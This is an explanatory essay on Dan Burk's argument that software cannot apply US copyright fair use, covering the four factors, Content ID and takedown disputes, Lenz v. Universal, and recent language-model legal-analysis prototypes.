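# Dan L. Burk's "Algorithmic Fair Use" and whether fair use can be automated

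## What is fair use, and why did Burk ask whether it could be automated?

Fair use is the exception in United States copyright law that lets people copy part, or sometimes all, of a protected work without the owner's permission if the use passes a loosely worded legal test. In "Algorithmic Fair Use", a 2019 essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, the law professor Dan L. Burk asked whether software could apply that test. He concluded that it could not, and that trying to automate the test would gradually change what the public and the courts take fair use to be.

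The question was practical because platforms such as YouTube already used software to find copyrighted material in people's uploads and act on it, and the software took no account of fair use. Burk thought that adding a fair use check, the seemingly obvious fix, might damage fair use about as badly as not having one did.

### The four factors

Judges developed fair use case by case, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976, as section 107. The section gives examples of purposes that may qualify, among them criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. It then directs courts to weigh four factors:

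1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or educational;
2. the nature of the work used;
3. the amount and importance of what the user took, compared with the whole work;
4. the effect on the work's market or value.

Congress attached no weights or thresholds to the four fair use factors, and the Supreme Court's decisions show that any single measurement settles little. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Court held that it was fair for viewers to record entire television programs to watch later. A year later, in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, it ruled against a magazine that had printed a few hundred words of Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because those words were the "heart" of the book. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Court held that the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of a song might be fair, even though the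 group had sold it after being refused a license.

In an earlier paper, *Fair Use Infrastructure for Rights Management Systems*, Burk and the law professor Julie E. Cohen (2001) gave two economic reasons for fair use. The first is that finding the owner and negotiating a license sometimes costs more than the use is worth, so the use would never happen without an exception. This doesn't explain the 2 Live Crew case, where the owner was easy to find and said no. The second reason, which does explain it, is that a parody or a hostile review benefits a public that pays the critic little or nothing, while the owner has every motive to refuse permission. There is also a free speech reason for fair use, since copyright restrains what people may say and fair use loosens that restraint.

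Nobody has to apply for fair use. The user makes a guess, goes ahead, and pays damages if a court later disagrees.

Many Commonwealth countries instead have fair dealing, an exception that covers only the purposes listed in the statute. American law also has narrow exceptions for specific uses, such as one that lets a government body or a nonprofit farming organization perform music at an agricultural fair. Fair use is open-ended, so it can apply to cases that legislators didn't think to list.

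### Rules, standards and microdirectives

Lawyers would call the agricultural fair exception a rule and fair use a standard. A rule fixes in advance what people may do, while a standard states a general test that a court applies to the facts afterwards. Quinlan and Wheliss, in *Rules Reign Supreme*, use driving as an example. A 45-mile-per-hour speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed is a standard, and whether a driver has met it depends on the traffic and the weather.

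Rules and standards differ in when most of the work is done. Legislators do most of the work on a rule before it takes effect, because they have to settle its content. A standard takes little work to enact but a lot to apply, since each dispute needs its own hearing. However, a standard can cover things nobody foresaw, as fair use covered the home video recorder. It also creates uncertainty, so a cautious teacher or filmmaker who cannot predict what a court will say may give up a lawful use.

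The property scholar Carol Rose called rules and standards crystals and mud, and argued in 1988 that each tends to turn into the other. H2O's open casebook *Crystals and Mud in Property Law* includes Rose's article and introduces it with the history of mortgages. Courts and legislatures soften strict terms to protect debtors, which makes the law less clear. Pressure then builds for clear new rules, which gain exceptions of their own. Burk also stressed the shift from standards to rules, which happens when judges find a standard laborious to apply and develop shortcuts that harden into rules. This shift matters most for fair use, because people are likely to replace a laborious standard with an easier, automatic substitute.

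Two other law professors, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, had predicted that the trade-off would disappear. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), they forecast that lawmakers would set a goal and machines would translate it into an enormous catalog of simple commands, called microdirectives, one for each situation a citizen might face. A driver might see a speed limit on the dashboard, calculated for that driver, the road and the current weather. It would be as definite as a fixed limit of 45 miles per hour but would take circumstances into account, as a "reasonable speed" standard does. With the copyright equivalent, a filmmaker could find out before putting a film online whether it could include a particular eleven-second clip of a song.

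Burk wrote the essay for a conference on this idea, the University of Chicago Law Review's *Symposium on Personalized Law*. The program lists an introductory lecture by Casey and Niblett, followed by a first panel on intellectual property. Burk was unpersuaded by the forecast, which seemed to assume that gathering information and striking bargains cost nothing, as the simplest economic models do. But fair use was a good test of the forecast because judges already use it to tailor copyright law to the person and the occasion, relying on a hearing rather than on data and prediction. If machines could take over legal tailoring in general, they should be able to take over fair use, and Burk meant the difficulties of automating it as a warning about automated law well beyond copyright.

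### Takedown notices and Content ID

Two systems govern most copyright disputes on a site like YouTube. Congress created the first, notice and takedown, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. A platform that stores users' uploads is not liable for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing material when a rightsholder complains. The complaint must identify the copyrighted work and the offending upload, and state a good faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorizes the use.

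The platform then tells the uploader, who can object by declaring under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was a mistake. If the objection meets the requirements, the platform forwards it to the rightsholder and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the rightsholder goes to court first. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in this process owes damages. The platform never has to decide whether a use is fair, and it keeps its legal protection by removing material quickly, so the process relies on the rightsholder's statement of good faith.

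Content ID is YouTube's own system and doesn't require a takedown notice. A rightsholder supplies a reference file, which is a copy of the song or film, and chooses in advance whether YouTube should block other people's matching uploads, leave them up and report their viewing figures to the rightsholder, or run advertisements on them and pay the rightsholder from the proceeds. Software reduces the file to a fingerprint, a compact numerical description of its sound or pictures that survives changes of format and quality. It then fingerprints each new upload and compares the two. If they match, YouTube takes the chosen action and records a claim, an assertion of ownership that the uploader can dispute, though few do.

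These steps measure very little of what the four factors cover. A fingerprint captures how a passage sounds or looks. The comparison shows how much of the upload matches, which bears on the amount taken. That is only half of the third factor, which also considers whether the passage was the heart of the work. The rightsholder picked the action before the video existed, so they cannot have considered its purpose. The footage matches equally well whether a critic shows twenty seconds of a film to explain how the director cut a scene or a fan posts the same twenty seconds without comment.

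### Lenz v. Universal

The lawsuit that brought fair use and automation together began with a person searching YouTube, not with Content ID or any other software. In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second home video of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". The Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016) recounts that she asks her thirteen-month-old son what he thinks of the music, and he bobs up and down. Universal administered Prince's publishing rights at the time, and a legal assistant named Sean Johnson searched YouTube for Prince songs every day. He looked for videos in which a song was recognizable and was either the focus of the video or played for a significant part of it. He skipped videos that had a second or less of music, or in which bar noise made the song unrecognizable. Universal's guidelines did not mention fair use.

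Johnson put Lenz's video on a takedown notice that listed more than 200 others. YouTube removed it in June and restored it in mid-July, after Lenz had found a lawyer and sent a second objection. She sued Universal for misrepresentation. A person had watched the video and made the decision but had not considered fair use, because nobody had told that person to look for it.

The Ninth Circuit rejected Universal's argument that fair use only excuses an infringement and that a rightsholder need not consider it before complaining. Under section 107, a fair use is not an infringement, so the law authorizes it. A rightsholder must therefore consider whether a use is fair before declaring that the law does not authorize it. This duty is limited, because the court followed its 2004 decision in *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* and asked only what the rightsholder sincerely believed.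 A rightsholder who considers fair use and sincerely reaches the wrong conclusion is not liable. The majority left it to a jury to decide whether Johnson's review amounted to consideration. Judge Milan Smith dissented on this point and would have ruled for Lenz outright, because Universal knew it had never looked at the video's purpose or its effect on the market.

When the court first decided the appeal, in September 2015, its opinion also discussed computer algorithms. The judges wrote, "without passing judgment", that algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground" for rightsholders facing a mass of uploads. The passage survives in The TMCA's *Ninth Circuit Does a Two-Step in "Dancing Baby" Case*. The judges' example, taken from a brief supporting Lenz, was a program that flags an upload only if its video and audio both match the same work and nearly all of it consists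 of that work. People like Johnson would review the rest.

This is much more modest than automating fair use. Such a program picks out near-complete copies, where a fair use defense is usually weak, and leaves the harder cases to people. Lenz's video had its own pictures, so it would have gone to a human reviewer. Some near-complete copies could still be fair use, since the viewers in the *Sony* case copied whole television programs and won.

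In March 2016 the court reissued its opinion without the passage. It also removed a sentence saying that the consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive", and its order included no reason for either change. The law firm WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) notes that the main holding stood. The TMCA took the deletion to raise doubts about automated notices, which may read too much into it. Universal had offered no evidence that it used a program to find Lenz's video, so the judges had been commenting on a question the case did not raise. The court kept the duty to consider fair use but no longer addressed whether a program could fulfill it.

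### Burk and Cohen on digital locks

Burk had considered a version of this question eighteen years before the essay, when he and Cohen wrote about rights management systems, the encryption and software that control what the buyer of a digital work can do with it. Another part of the DMCA forbids people to break these locks or distribute tools for breaking them. A lock that prevents all copying also prevents fair copying, so Burk and Cohen asked whether someone could design one that allowed fair uses.

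The direct method would be to program the lock to allow a set number of extracted bits, minutes on screen, or plays. Burk and Cohen thought that, "at least for now", this would not capture "even the shadow of fair use". A scholar searching a text for a theme, or an engineer taking apart a program to build a compatible one, needs the entire work and may be entitled to it, while in another setting copying much less can be unfair. To cover every combination, designers would have to foresee uses that did not yet exist. Courts also keep adapting fair use to new conditions, but the code would not change unless programmers updated it.

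They were only slightly more favorable toward simple defaults, in which everyone agrees to treat a fixed amount of copying as fair. They thought rightsholders would concede too little in negotiations, and that users and courts would come to treat the agreed minimum as the maximum, as had already happened with the photocopying guidelines that educators and publishers negotiated in 1976.

The remaining option was to have people decide, but it mattered a great deal who they were. Rightsholders would refuse permission to their critics. Courts could decide in advance, but only well-funded companies would pay for that, and spontaneous uses would vanish. Any system that required users to apply would also take away the anonymity that readers of printed books have.

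Burk and Cohen settled on a two-part system. First, locks would have built-in defaults modeled on customary personal, noncommercial copying, and the owner of an American work could enforce the copyright only if the lock included them. The law would state that fair use could extend beyond these defaults. Second, for anything more, a user would go to a public institution, preferably the Library of Congress, which would hold keys to the locks. Owners who declined to deposit a key would lose legal protection against people breaking that lock, in effect giving users a "right to hack". The institution would keep its records private and reveal a user's identity only under a court order, on a showing of actual piracy.

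The key holder would not judge fair use either. It would issue keys through a simple online form without examining the applicant's reasons, and the user would then take the same risk of a lawsuit as someone using a photocopier. Burk and Cohen brought in a human institution so that the user would still decide first whether a use was fair, and a court would decide afterwards.

A 2002 document on the website Cover Pages called this the only proposal so far that would let digital locks protect existing fair uses. Congress never adopted it, and Burk later grew wary of the built-in defaults. By 2019, the technical objection was also dated. Burk and Cohen had imagined programmers writing out the conditions of fairness by hand, but machine learning offered a way to find patterns in cases that courts had already decided.

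## Why does Burk think a machine cannot decide fair use?

In *Algorithmic Fair Use*, Burk thought hand-written instructions would fail on the factors that matter most. A system that learned from past cases might do better, but it would find only a correlation with past rulings, which is not a legal decision.

### Writing the test as instructions

Burk uses the exception for music at agricultural fairs as an example of law that a programmer might be able to write as code. The program could check the location of the performance and search calendars and advertisements for a fair. It might also need a register of nonprofit organizations. These facts are already recorded, and the statute determines the legal result. Even here, Burk expected some difficulty, because listed purposes such as "educational use" and "news reporting" are harder to define in code than they look.

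Nobody has recorded how much a use harms the market, which is the fourth factor. A court usually has to estimate sales that never happened, sometimes in markets that don't exist yet. The harm in *Harper & Row* was unusually easy to trace because *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print an excerpt from Ford's memoirs before the book came out, then canceled and withheld half the fee after *The Nation* published first.

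Even with perfect sales figures, a program would also need someone to specify which losses count as market harm. A savage review can ruin a film's ticket sales, but the law does not treat that as market harm, because a film's owner has no right to control criticism of it. A pirated copy that reduced ticket sales by the same amount would count.

Identifying the "heart" of a work raises a similar difficulty. In *Harper & Row* the Court relied on what people in publishing thought of the passages. A *Time* editor had described the chapters on Richard Nixon's pardon as the most interesting and moving in the manuscript, and *The Nation*'s editor testified that a paraphrase would not have conveyed Ford's certainty. A program analyzing the text of the memoirs would find neither opinion.

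### How much is too much?

The amount copied should be the easiest factor to automate, since computers are good at counting. In *Fair Use by Design*, Elkin-Koren (2017) argues for building fair use into platforms' software and suggests that a program could give a higher fair use score to an upload with less than 10 percent similarity to the original.

Three cases show how this signal would perform. *The Nation* quoted 300 to 400 words of a manuscript that, according to the dissenting justices, ran to 200,000 words. The viewers in *Sony* recorded whole programs. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), Google had scanned millions of complete library books for a search engine that showed users only short snippets. The federal appeals court noted that even a determined searcher could piece together no more than 16 percent of a book.

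| Case | Share of the original | 10 percent signal | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harper & Row* | 0.15 to 0.2% | Favors fair use | Not fair |
| *Sony* | 100% | No help to the user | Fair |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* | 100% scanned, at most 16% visible | No help to the user | Fair |

In each of these cases, the share of the original work that was copied suggests the wrong outcome. Measuring the quotations as a share of *The Nation*'s article might have worked better in *Harper & Row*, because they made up 13 to 18 percent of its 2,250 words. The Supreme Court mentioned that share, although section 107 requires courts to compare the amount taken with the original work. A programmer would have to choose one comparison or decide how to combine them.

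Landmark cases are a hard test of the threshold, since easy disputes rarely become landmark cases, and Elkin-Koren offered it as only one signal among several. The threshold does only slightly better in a broader sample. Barton Beebe, a law professor at New York University, examined 148 federal opinions through 2019 in which the defendant had copied an entire work, and courts had found fair use in 41 percent of them. Once Beebe allowed for other findings, such as the purpose of the use, copying the whole work had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, so the percentage copied means little without knowing the purpose.

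### Stand-ins for purpose and market

Since a program cannot observe purpose directly, Elkin-Koren proposes that it look for clues outside the work. A web address ending in .edu or .gov could identify a school or a government agency. Uploaders could tag their videos as educational, commercial or personal. Advertising could show that a use is commercial, which could in turn stand in for its effect on the market.

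These clues are cheap to collect, but each misses a good deal:

- **Type of user.** A teacher who posts to a video platform has the platform's address, not a school's. Elkin-Koren describes a 24-minute lecture on copyright by the Harvard law professor William Fisher, which came down after a complaint from Sony Music over about a minute of recorded song. Any viewer could have recognized it as teaching. A university can also copy for reasons that have nothing to do with teaching.
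- **Tags.** Uploaders choose their own, and would soon learn which one the program favored.
- **Advertising.** In Beebe's sample, courts found fair use in 37 percent of the opinions that classed the use as commercial, and rejected it in 23 percent of those that classed it as noncommercial. On YouTube the advertisements may be there only because a rightsholder chose them through Content ID.

In *Can Algorithms Promote Fair Use?*, Yu (2020) offers an ingenious way to identify the "heart" of a work using audience data. Amazon has data on which passages Kindle readers highlight most, and Netflix has data on which scenes its subscribers replay. Yu admits that these are imperfect proxies but considers them powerful evidence of what people find important. They may well be better evidence than one editor's opinion. But Ford's memoirs were unpublished, so they would have had no highlights, and neither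 would most obscure works. Readers also tend to mark lines that stand well on their own, which are not necessarily the lines that sell a book.

For market harm, Yu suggests that software could gather far more sales information than the parties usually have and analyze it faster than an economist could. That would help estimate losses, but it would not settle whether a loss caused by parody or criticism should count.

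### Patterns in past rulings

A learning system avoids some of this because nobody has to define the "heart" in advance. It receives many past cases with their outcomes and finds the features that go with a ruling of fair use. This could work only if the outcomes follow a pattern, and Burk accepted that they seem to.

Elkin-Koren summarizes Beebe's study of more than 300 decisions from 1978 to 2005, which found an almost perfect correlation between a judge's finding on market effect, the fourth fair use factor, and the final result. Beebe later extended the count to 579 opinions from 435 cases through 2019. Among the unreversed majority opinions that decided whether the use was fair, 169 found that the fourth factor weighed against fair use, and all but three of them rejected the defense. Another 154 found that it weighed in favor, and all but nine upheld the defense. Someone who knew only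 the judge's finding on market effect could therefore have predicted 96 percent of these 323 results.

Courts are almost as consistent about transformative uses, which add something new with a further purpose or different character. After the Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Campbell*, 75 of the 78 opinions in Beebe's sample that called a use transformative also found it fair. Law professor Jiarui Liu studied all reported decisions on transformative use through January 1, 2017 and found a similar rate, 94 percent, according to the blog post *Jiarui Liu on the Dominance and Ambiguity of Transformative Use* (2019).

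These numbers make automation look more promising than it is, because the predictions use the judge's finding on market harm, which is itself part of the decision. Beebe found that judges often use this fourth factor to pull together their views on the other three. A platform would have only the video, with no judge's finding to use.

Sag's *Predicting Fair Use* (2012) comes closer to the real task. It examines more than 280 cases using facts that the parties could have known before trial. A shift in creative purpose between the original and the new work made fair use more likely, while direct commercial use made it less likely. Sag found no significant effect from copying only part of a work, which further weakens the case for the 10 percent signal. *Fair Use*, Sag's later summary of this research, describes the doctrine as more rational and consistent than its critics suggest. But identifying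 facts that shift the odds still falls short of predicting individual cases correctly.

A machine would also have few examples to learn from. McJohn and McJohn (2019), in *Fair Use and Machine Learning*, point out that there are hundreds of reported fair use cases, but machine learning works best with many more. The data are also "noisy", meaning similar cases sometimes come out differently. They suggest collecting the decisions that websites make, paying people to label invented examples, or using decision trees, a simpler method that can work with less data and shows how it reached each answer. But a system trained on websites' decisions would learn what websites do, whether or not it is lawful.

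### What a correlation leaves out

Burk's deeper objection would apply even if there were plenty of cases to train on. He borrows a point from the computer scientist Bill Smart, who says that a face detector really detects sets of pixel values that often appeared with faces in its training pictures. A fair use detector would likewise detect numbers that often appeared with judicial findings of fair use in its training cases. Somebody has to decide whether such a correlation means anything. Researchers once found that butter production in Bangladesh tracked the American stock market, and a person had to dismiss this as a coincidence.

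Before the training, people also decide which cases to include, how to sort works and uses into categories, and what weight to give each measurement. If the system sets the weights itself, people decide what it should be trained to match. Burk concludes that algorithms "do not make judgments" but are the products of human judgment.

The choice of training cases can matter a lot. Of the 25 district court opinions on fair use that Beebe found for 2018, 18 concerned photographs. A system trained mainly on recent opinions would have many examples of websites borrowing news photos but few of film criticism. It would also learn the courts' mistakes. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court limited an earlier presumption that commercial uses harm the market, yet Beebe found 30 later opinions that cited the presumption without the limit. A program built to match the courts would probably repeat this error,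 which a judge who noticed it should avoid.

### What language models have changed

Burk wrote before language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text, could read and discuss a legal opinion. In *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ho, Colby and Fisher (2025) built a prototype that does this for fair use. The tool is for creators who face takedowns without a lawyer. Fisher is the professor whose lecture was taken down.

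The team collected 209 cases, containing 283 opinions from 51 courts. A language model copied out the passages on the facts, each of the four factors and the conclusion. When a user describes a dispute, the program looks for relevant precedents and ranks each one by a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × similarity of text) + (w₂ × citations) + (w₃ × rank of court)

The three weights add up to 1. The citation measure counts a citation more when it comes from a widely cited opinion. The model then works through the factors one at a time, using the precedents it retrieved.

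In a preliminary test on 20 copyright complaints that courts had never resolved, Ho and colleagues compared two settings of the program. With all the weight on textual similarity, the retrieved opinions averaged 0.753 for similarity and 0.026 for citation authority, on scales from 0 to 1. With equal weight on each, similarity fell to 0.521 and authority rose to 0.213, as one would expect once the program rewarded authority. The test measured which precedents the program found. It could not check whether the program reached the right answer, because the complaints had no rulings to compare against. The team acknowledges that trading similarity for authority might make the analysis worse.

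*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a text copies too much of an author's protected expression under European Union law. Its framework uses a language model to judge similarity in narrative voice, character, plot, world-building and the order of scenes, then combines the judgments through weighted steps. The framework concerns infringement, not exceptions to it, but it involves the kind of qualitative comparison that once seemed impossible for code.

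Some of Burk's technical premises now look dated. Programmers no longer have to reduce "criticism" or "news reporting" to exact conditions, since a language model can process a video's narration and describe what the speaker is doing with each clip. The shortage of cases matters less because the model gets its ability to process language from training on other text, and it can retrieve the opinions when needed. A few hundred cases may still be too few to test the model properly, especially for unusual uses.

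These systems still depend on human choices. In the prototype, the user sets the weights by hand, and in the European framework, the designers chose which aspects of a story to compare. People also choose which cases to include. Ho and colleagues tried to find all the relevant precedents and ended up with 209 cases through 2025, fewer than half of the 435 that Beebe had counted through 2019.

### A standard that moves

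Burk also asked which version of fair use a machine would contain. Judges have kept changing the doctrine since 1976, most notably by adding the idea of transformative use. Burk and Cohen warned in 2001 that code does not change until someone updates it. In the essay, Burk added that updates would not solve the problem, because each new version interacts with other software in unexpected ways and departs further from the original design.

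Beebe's figures give some support to the worry that automation would freeze the law. Through 2005, courts found fair use in only 27 percent of the opinions in which the defendant had copied an entire work. The figure for the longer period was 41 percent, although the two samples are not quite the same. A program trained in 2005 would probably have counted complete copying more heavily against fair use than later courts did. But Beebe also found that most relationships between the factors and the outcome had barely changed in four decades, so an old program might do reasonably well until the law changed sharply.

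*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) was such a turn. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith to use her portrait of Prince once, as the basis for an illustration by Andy Warhol, who went on to make a series from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series for a magazine cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. A trial court ruled for the foundation, partly because Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning. The Supreme Court held that a new meaning was not enough to win the first factor when both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. It confined its ruling to the magazine license and took no position on the original works. The same picture could therefore be fair in one setting and unfair in another, and comparing the two images would not show the difference.

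The prototype by Ho and colleagues has *Warhol* in its collection but ranks it too low, because a recent decision has had little time to be cited. This is a milder problem than frozen code, because a user can reduce the weight on citations, and the team suggests adjusting the measure for a case's age. But someone still has to know that the law has changed.

Yu accepts that software will always lag behind the latest ruling, but replies that internet users and copyright enforcement staff don't keep up with the case law either. That seems a good answer to the worry about freezing the law. Burk's claim that updates almost guarantee drift is weaker, because he supports it with general research on how algorithms change rather than an example from law, and because engineers could run each new version on decided cases to see which answers had changed.

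Such a check would not help where courts disagree. In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district decided, two days apart, whether companies could train language models on copyrighted books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use. He dismissed the fear that the model would flood the market with competing books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing authors. As *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the ruling did not excuse the use of pirated books.

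In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company on training but called that comparison inapt. He thought a flood of competing works could be the kind of harm that defeats fair use. In his view, Meta won because these authors had offered too little evidence of it. A system trained only on outcomes would record both cases as wins for training and miss what a lawyer would learn from the opinions, which is that the next group of authors should bring better evidence of market harm. A language model could generate the same advice, but it could not determine which judge was right, because the law had not yet settled the point.

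### Prediction and authority

Burk's essay argues that machines cannot reliably predict how a court would rule on fair use, and that even a good prediction is not a court's decision. Better technology is relevant mainly to the first claim, which was always more open to challenge because of the patterns that Beebe and Sag found. That claim has been neither proved nor disproved, since correlations across past cases and tests of retrieval do not show how often a program would agree with a judge on a new dispute.

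The second claim does not depend on accuracy. Elkin-Koren reports Sag's finding that defendants do better when the copyright owner is an individual than when it is a corporation. Beebe's later figures show the same pattern. A program built only to predict outcomes should use this fact, because it makes the predictions more accurate. But a judge could hardly give it as a reason, since nothing in the four factors makes a use fairer because an individual owns the work.

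Courts owe the parties reasons as well as a correct answer. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, stress that a judge must justify each step so that the parties can challenge it on appeal and the public can examine it. Burk concedes that judges' real reasoning is never fully visible either. But judges are public officials, and he objects to handing their policy choices to software engineers whom the public cannot identify or hold to account. A language model can write out reasons, but they may not match how it reached the answer, and they do not give the losing party a way to appeal.

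Yu wonders whether society might still accept automated decisions that agree closely enough with those of judges. That probably depends on how the prediction is used. Copyright lawyers also predict what courts will decide, and nobody minds that they lack a judge's authority, because clients can ignore the advice and take the risk. The objection has much more force when a platform removes a video based on the prediction.

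## What happens when platforms enforce copyright automatically?

Burk's main worry was what routine removals would do to people's idea of fair use. Burk argued that if platforms adopted a program that only approximated the legal test, its limits would become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" about what is fair. The process would have four stages:

1. A filter blocks or claims a video, and for practical purposes that settles whether the video infringes.
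2. Few uploaders object, because an automatic claim costs almost nothing and a legal challenge costs a lot.
3. Uploaders learn what the filter lets through and make their work to fit.
4. Schools, businesses and eventually courts adopt the filter's limits as a quick substitute for the four factors.

A program that learns from new data could make this worse. If people stopped posting long clips, a program retrained on recent uploads would have few lawful examples of them and might flag the next one as suspicious.

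Content ID is an imperfect test of this prediction because it looks for matches and does not apply any version of fair use. It can show whether people give in to a filter, but not whether they would believe a program's finding that their video was not fair use. Such a finding would probably carry more authority than a match alone.

### The 1976 classroom guidelines

Burk's evidence that courts might go along comes from classroom photocopying. While Congress was revising the Copyright Act in 1976, educators and publishers negotiated limits on copying for classes and reported them to the responsible committee. A teacher could copy a whole poem if it had fewer than 250 words and fitted on two pages, or up to 250 words of a longer one. For prose, the limit was a complete article, story or essay of under 2,500 words, or an excerpt of up to 1,000 words or 10 percent of the work, whichever was less,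 though a teacher could always take 500 words.

Congress never enacted these numbers. A court applying the four factors might find 250 words of a poem too much, or might allow many more. But employers and professional societies advised people to stay within the guidelines, copyright owners cited them in lawsuits as the limit of fair use, and some judges used them as a sign of what was fair. Burk thinks this happened because the guidelines gave judges a ready-made rule.

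This is a good precedent for the idea that convenience can give an unofficial number legal weight. Burk expected software to have an even stronger influence. That seems right for uploaders, who can't ignore a block the way a teacher could ignore the guidelines and photocopy anyway. It is less obvious for judges. They could respectably cite the guidelines, which both sides had negotiated and a congressional report had printed, but a platform's matching settings are private and can change at any time.

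### Who objects to a claim?

YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, almost 7 million a day, according to figures from its transparency report cited in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rightsholders used the system, so they averaged about 1,500 claims each per day, far too many to check for fair use by hand.

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of these roughly 2.5 billion claims, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of the disputes, or about 8.7 million. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage before court, when YouTube restores the video unless the rightsholder sues. Fewer than 1 percent of those, or at most 106, led to a lawsuit.

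A more detailed breakdown from YouTube, covering claims made in the second half of 2023, shows where people gave up:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed or appealed directly | 4,274,678 |
| Disputes that failed | 1,405,147 |
| Appeals, including direct ones | 179,008 |
| Appeals that failed | 81,833 |
| Failed appeals that led to a removal | 13,486 |
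| Formal DMCA objections to those removals | 2,996 |

After losing a dispute, 94 percent of uploaders went no further. After a failed appeal, 84 percent canceled the appeal or deleted the video.

The rightsholder who made the claim decides both the dispute and the appeal. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, points out that rejecting a dispute has no consequences for the rightsholder, while rejecting an appeal requires a formal takedown notice, with possible damages for misrepresentation. The duty to consider fair use recognized in *Lenz* applies only to that notice. In 2025 uploaders won 75 percent of their appeals against rejected disputes. Uploaders who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, but the figure also suggests that many rightsholders reject disputes when they aren't prepared to defend their claims.

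Uploaders take a bigger risk at this point too. A takedown notice puts a "strike" on the account, and YouTube may close an account with three strikes. In *Copyright Gossip*, Kaye and Gray (2021) add that YouTube's contracts with some music companies can prevent uploaders from appealing or formally objecting. Unhappy users can't easily take their audience elsewhere, as the digital rights group EFF complained after YouTube's first transparency report.

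Some creators accept takedowns even when they believe their work is fair use. Sag cites a survey of almost 500 documentary filmmakers, 23 percent of whom had lost a video to a takedown notice. Of these, 60 percent were confident that their work was fair use, yet many did not contest the removal.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who has written books on copyright, had a similar experience in 2013. A record company, Liberation Music, sent a takedown notice for his 49-minute lecture, which included five clips of people dancing to a song by the band Phoenix, each between 10 and 47 seconds long. Lessig objected, but withdrew the objection when the company threatened to sue. He later sued with the help of unpaid lawyers, which few uploaders could find, and Liberation agreed to pay damages and conceded that the use was fair.

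### Why the figures give no error rate

Strong evidence shows that few people challenge claims, but it is harder to tell how many claims they should have challenged. If every undisputed claim in 2025 was correct and every successful dispute exposed a mistake, 0.35 percent of all claims were wrong. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as uploaders won disputes, about 1.7 billion claims were wrong. Neither assumption about undisputed claims is plausible, because people are more likely to dispute a claim that looks wrong, but fear or indifference keeps some from disputing bad ones.

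Many uploaders may not dispute Content ID claims because they don't mind them. Rightsholders chose to earn money from more than 90 percent of claims in 2025, which usually leaves the video up with advertisements. A hobbyist who never expected income loses little from this. Uploaders objected to 9.9 percent of the removals that rightsholders requested through YouTube's public web form, almost twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. A removal hurts the uploader more, and the form also attracts more false claims because anyone can use it.

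The success rate also includes claims that rightsholders let lapse. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that a dispute counts as resolved for the uploader if the rightsholder withdraws the claim or doesn't answer within 30 days. Some rightsholders may not have answered because they didn't think the video was worth their time. The published total of 8.7 million wins combines the two outcomes, so nobody outside YouTube can work out how many claims lapsed.

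### Ownership errors and fair use errors

These totals also mix fair use with different problems. In August 2012, Scripps News gave Content ID an entire broadcast as a reference file. The broadcast included NASA's public-domain footage of its Curiosity rover landing on Mars, and Content ID blocked NASA's own video. Sag classes this as a mistake about ownership. Other problems are matching errors, such as the music company EMI's claim that an hour-long recording of a cat purring contained one of its songs.

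Ownership mistakes still happen. IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026) reports that Media Nov Records got YouTube to take down Samantha Shokin's own recording of "Bre Petrunko", a public-domain Bulgarian folk song. The company later withdrew its claim. According to YouTube, the most common problem with reference files is that rightsholders supply material they don't exclusively own, and one bad file can affect thousands of videos. Even a perfect fair use program would not prevent these mistakes, because Shokin and NASA needed no exception to use their own recordings.

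In *Buffy vs Edward*, the video artist Jonathan McIntosh cut together scenes from the *Twilight* films and the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* so that Buffy rejects the *Twilight* hero as a stalker. In October 2012 the film studio Lionsgate claimed the six-minute remix through Content ID and put advertisements on it. The match was correct and Lionsgate owned the *Twilight* footage, so the only question was whether McIntosh's use of it was fair. Lionsgate rejected his dispute, then dropped the claim when he appealed, almost two months after making it. But Lionsgate also had a second claim, on the images alone, and this time it rejected both his dispute and his appeal. YouTube removed the remix and restored it only after McIntosh filed a formal objection under the DMCA.

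Nobody knows how common such cases are. YouTube's nearest figure covers takedown requests, not Content ID claims. In the second half of 2023, YouTube refused 0.42 percent of requests from its public web form because the sender had not adequately answered a question about fair use or a similar exception, and 6.17 percent as likely false assertions of ownership. But YouTube asks about exceptions only in some cases, so the 0.42 percent probably leaves out many fair uses.

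Objections from uploaders are not a reliable measure either. YouTube declined to forward 76 percent of the formal objections it received over the same period, because they were incomplete or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material. YouTube gives the example of an uploader who wrote, "I gave credit to the copyright owner", which is not a defense.

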